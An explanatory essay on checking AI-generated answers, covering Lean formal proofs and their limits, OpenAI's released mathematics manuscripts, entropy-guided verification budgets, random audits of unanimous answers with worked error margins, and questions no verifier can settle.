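A proof can cover infinitely many cases. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one. Many mathematicians write such proofs in Lean, a programming language designed for this purpose. Formal checking also finds errors that human reviewers miss. The company Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra with a famously long proof.

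Lean checks whether the proof establishes the formal statement, but people must decide whether that statement means what they intended. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write it in Lean uses the type of natural numbers, which includes zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

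Lean would reject any proof of this false version, which would expose the mistake. A more dangerous mistake makes the statement true but trivial. For example, a theorem about all natural numbers below zero can be proved whatever it concludes, because there are no such numbers.

Checking a statement can take a lot of work. Axiom's version of the classification theorem relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, a set of exceptional cases. The author considers the proof itself the best evidence that the definitions are right. This is plausible because a wrong definition would probably have made such a complicated statement false and impossible to prove.

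Someone also has to run the check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the author could check it only on a powerful machine that the company provided. The checker can also be faulty. Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept an invalid proof.

### The 722 manuscripts

For example, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on October 6, 2026, after an unreleased model produced results on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced that many of the proofs came with Lean versions. According to Xena, about 45% of the papers had some Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

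The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, so the withdrawals don't show that Lean missed an error. They are also weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable, because all three came from one mistake, and a mistake placed in a paper at random would have a 55% chance of falling in one without code.

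The stronger reason to trust the formal proofs is that Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, whereas a human reader can overlook it. But this protection only covers what the code proves. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and estimates that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main result.

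Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. It also counted 14 papers that had needed repairs, which it describes as normal for new mathematics. In November, Xena reported that many of the necessary checks were still outstanding but saw no reason to expect them to fail.

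### Using entropy to decide what to check

Outside checks cost more than sampling. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 costs about $1.16 per claim, and a human expert costs much more. Semantic entropy can help by showing which answers are most likely to be wrong.

Imaginary system A from the AUROC comparison gave 1,000 answers, of which 300 were wrong. Suppose its owner can afford to check 250 of them. A random selection would contain 75 errors on average, while the 250 answers with high entropy contain 200. At $1.16 per answer, checking 250 answers costs $290, compared with $1,160 for checking all of them.

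The best use of the budget depends on what happens to the answers that nobody checks. If users see all of them, checking high-entropy answers first removes the most errors. If the system already withholds high-entropy answers, checking them only recovers the 50 that are right. The errors that reach users are then the 100 among the 750 unanimous answers.

Sampling also gives a verifier more answers to choose from. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that this is why extra samples help in mathematics and programming, where a verifier can filter out wrong candidates. They also argue that voting without a verifier often fails. In the Sotorasib example, ten samples gave three candidates, and a search could show that G12C is the right one. If all ten had given G12D, a search could still rule out that answer, but there would be no correct sample to select.

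### Auditing unanimous answers

Entropy can't show how many of the unanimous answers are wrong, but a random audit can estimate the number. The auditor picks unanimous answers at random, checks each against outside evidence and calculates the share e that are wrong. For a reasonably large audit of n answers, the approximate 95% range is

e ± 1.96 √(e(1 − e)/n).

Suppose system A goes on to give many thousands of unanimous answers, and an audit of 100 of them finds 13 errors. The estimated error rate is 13%, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87/100), or 6.6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between about 6% and 20%. Although this range is wide, it shows that unanimity is far from a guarantee that an answer is true.

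The calculation assumes that the auditor is always right. Suppose instead that an automatic checker flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, roughly as DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 did. If 13% of the answers are wrong, it will flag about 19%. The auditor can correct for this with the formula

error rate = (share flagged − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10),

which gives (0.19 − 0.10)/0.70, or about 13%. But the correction also magnifies the random variation:

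| Answers audited | Margin with a perfect auditor | Margin with the automatic checker |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±6.6 points | ±11.0 points |
| 400 | ±3.3 points | ±5.5 points |
| 1,600 | ±1.6 points | ±2.8 points |

Auditing four times as many answers halves the margin in both columns. A larger audit doesn't help if the checker's assumed detection rate is wrong, which is a particular risk here because unanimous errors include misconceptions that the checker may share or find repeated on the web. If the checker detects only 40% of unanimous errors instead of the assumed 80%, it will flag about 14% of the answers, and the formula will give an error rate of about 6%. To avoid this, experts should check a random sample of the audited answers, including ones the checker accepted.

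Reviewing only disagreements would also miss shared errors. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues had specialists reconsider their verdicts when an AI checker disagreed. In the first round of reviews, the specialist and the checker were both wrong on 11.2% of the test claims, and none of these verdicts improved. A random audit also includes cases with no disagreement, so it can find such errors if the auditor has better evidence.

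An audit's result applies only to the kinds of questions it samples and the period it covers. Separate audits of 100 unanimous answers would easily reveal the gap between MedQA and the expert-level medical questions described earlier, but one combined audit would give an average that is accurate for neither set. Audits also need repeating as the facts change.

### Questions without an available verifier

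No one can check some answers, such as forecasts, against outside evidence when the user needs them. Nobody can yet look up who will win next year's election. A developer can record the model's forecasts and score them later, and that record may indicate how far to trust the model's next forecast, but it can't confirm that the forecast is true.

Questions at the edge of scientific knowledge raise a similar difficulty. DeepFact-Eval can search the literature but not run new experiments, so it can't settle a claim nobody has studied.

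Experts may disagree about what the evidence shows even when there is plenty of it. *NewsBench* (2026) asked experts to check claims about the news, and their agreement was only 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. One claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most" requires. *NewsBench* had senior experts settle such cases, but a checker that matches their labels has learned their standards as well as the facts.

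*Position* considers the objection that open-ended answers have no single truth to check against, and replies that they still contain factual claims. A lawyer can argue a case in many ways, but each precedent cited either exists or doesn't. The precedents are therefore worth checking, though this won't settle whether the argument is right.

Private facts have definite answers, but the checker can't look them up. If someone asks whether their father took his tablets this morning, a web search won't find the answer, and ten samples that agree on "yes" aren't evidence that he did. The father may know, or the pill box may show whether he took them.
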